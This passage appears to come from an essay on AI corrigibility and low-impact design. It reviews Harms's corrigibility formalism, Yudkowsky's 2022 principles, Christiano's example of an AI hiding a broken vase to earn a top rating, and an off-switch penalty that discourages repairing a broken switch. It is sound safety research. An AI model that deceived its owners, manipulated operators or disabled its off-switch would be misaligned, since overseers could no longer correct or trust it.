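*0. CAST* now has a note saying that the formalism "failed catastrophically". The formalism was Harms's most precise statement of a goal that was supposed to produce restraint, but it rewards about the largest impact possible. This doesn't refute the informal argument, and Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target if people insist on building AGI. But we shouldn't assume that a goal will produce restraint just because it sounds right.

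Harms has also become less confident that developers could reach corrigibility gradually. He had hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help its makers fix its remaining flaws. He now thinks that making an AI slightly more corrigible could require a large change to its design, which might undo earlier progress. He also expects that developers without a better theory of how minds work will run out of visible flaws to fix long before the AI is safe.

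Experiments could help settle whether restraint comes with the other properties. Potham and Harms plan to train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. They list core tests of whether the models accept shutdown and changes of goal, are open about their reasoning, and handle ambiguous instructions, but none for side effects.

Their sample training text would also make a positive result hard to interpret, because it includes the instruction that a corrigible agent's actions should be easy to reverse, along with the dictionary and refrigerator examples. A model that avoided side effects after this training might only be following those instructions. A better test would leave every example of low impact out of the training data and then measure the model's side effects.

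### Yudkowsky's list from 2022

Yudkowsky's 2022 list of corrigibility principles also includes low impact, but he doesn't derive it from a single disposition. He wrote the list for an online novel in which a civilization works out in advance how to build a limited AI in an emergency. The list has over a dozen entries. Besides having low impact, the AI should have a bounded task and an off-switch, look for adequate solutions instead of the best ones, prefer ordinary methods to exotic ones, and avoid modeling other minds in detail.

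The principles partly back each other up. In one scenario, the AI suspects that hostile aliens are simulating it and will punish it unless it manipulates its operators. Yudkowsky writes that several of the principles should each be enough to stop this from being lethal. A designer who expects some safeguards to fail has a reason to include low impact even if it has nothing to do with deference.

Under the low-impact entry, a solution should have few effects beyond those that almost any moderate way of doing the task would have. Yudkowsky warns against minimizing impact, because an AI that did so might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died anyway. His entry on shutdown also relies on low impact. Pressing the switch should stop the AI's plans and anything it has built, with little further effect on the world.

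The last principle is that a system might be able to understand corrigibility as one compact concept and invent the pieces its builders had left out. The builders in the novel find this elegant but much harder to define than the rest of the list, and they wouldn't attempt it in a hurry. Harms has a similar idea and wants to make it the whole plan.

Before publishing his list, Yudkowsky invited others to write their own. Paul Christiano replied that a list of principles seemed the wrong level of abstraction. He didn't see how anyone would use a long list of aspects such as "shuts down when asked", and thought it more useful to study what makes a system corrigible, either in how people produce it or in how it works.

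Christiano's own example is an AI that accidentally breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. You would give its best honest response a good rating and its worse responses lower ones. But if it hid the accident so well that you never noticed, you would mistakenly give it the highest rating. Christiano thinks the gap between these two kinds of highly rated behavior, keeping you informed and fooling you, makes corrigibility a natural category. He admits he can't define the gap formally.

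This account unifies corrigibility without including low impact. Fooling the owner about the broken vase makes the AI incorrigible, but the breakage itself doesn't. Another participant in the discussion suggested a connection in the opposite direction from Harms's, in which some forms of low impact make deception harder because an elaborate cover-up may require complex changes to the environment. The participant added that this doesn't work reliably, since an AI can tell a simple lie without changing much.

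### An off-switch head that is an impact penalty

Even designs that separate deference from low impact can use the same mathematics for both. In the five-head design of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the switch-access head, U₂, penalizes any expected change in w, which is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The low-impact head, U₄, averages the same kind of penalty over several auxiliary rewards. The two formulas are identical when w is the only auxiliary reward, so U₂ is itself an impact penalty.

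Nayebi also allows w to be one of several auxiliary rewards in U₄, in which case the agent is penalized twice for breaking the switch. If switch access has weight 8, low impact has weight 5, and there are five auxiliary rewards, the penalty for breaking a working switch is at least 8 + 5/5 = 9. Nayebi introduces the impact penalty as a way to meet the desiderata that the agent neither prevent nor cause a button press.

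Because U₂ shares its formula with impact penalties, the head that protects oversight also has one of their weaknesses. It penalizes repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one. The repair changes w from 0 to 1 and the breakage changes it from 1 to 0, but the absolute value makes U₂ equal −1 in both cases. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair its safety measures or at least report the damage, but U₂ discourages the repair. Penalizing a change in w only when w decreases would fix the problem.

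People who favor separation can rightly reply that a limit on one kind of impact is very different from a general limit, but a designer still has to decide what the narrow limit should cover. The switch needs electricity, and Nayebi suggests the power supply as another possible auxiliary reward. The designer might then add the overseers' health, since they have to be able to press the switch, and the line that carries their orders. Each addition rules out more actions for the sake of oversight. Flooding the valley is still allowed if the overseers live on high ground, unless the power line to the switch runs along the valley floor.
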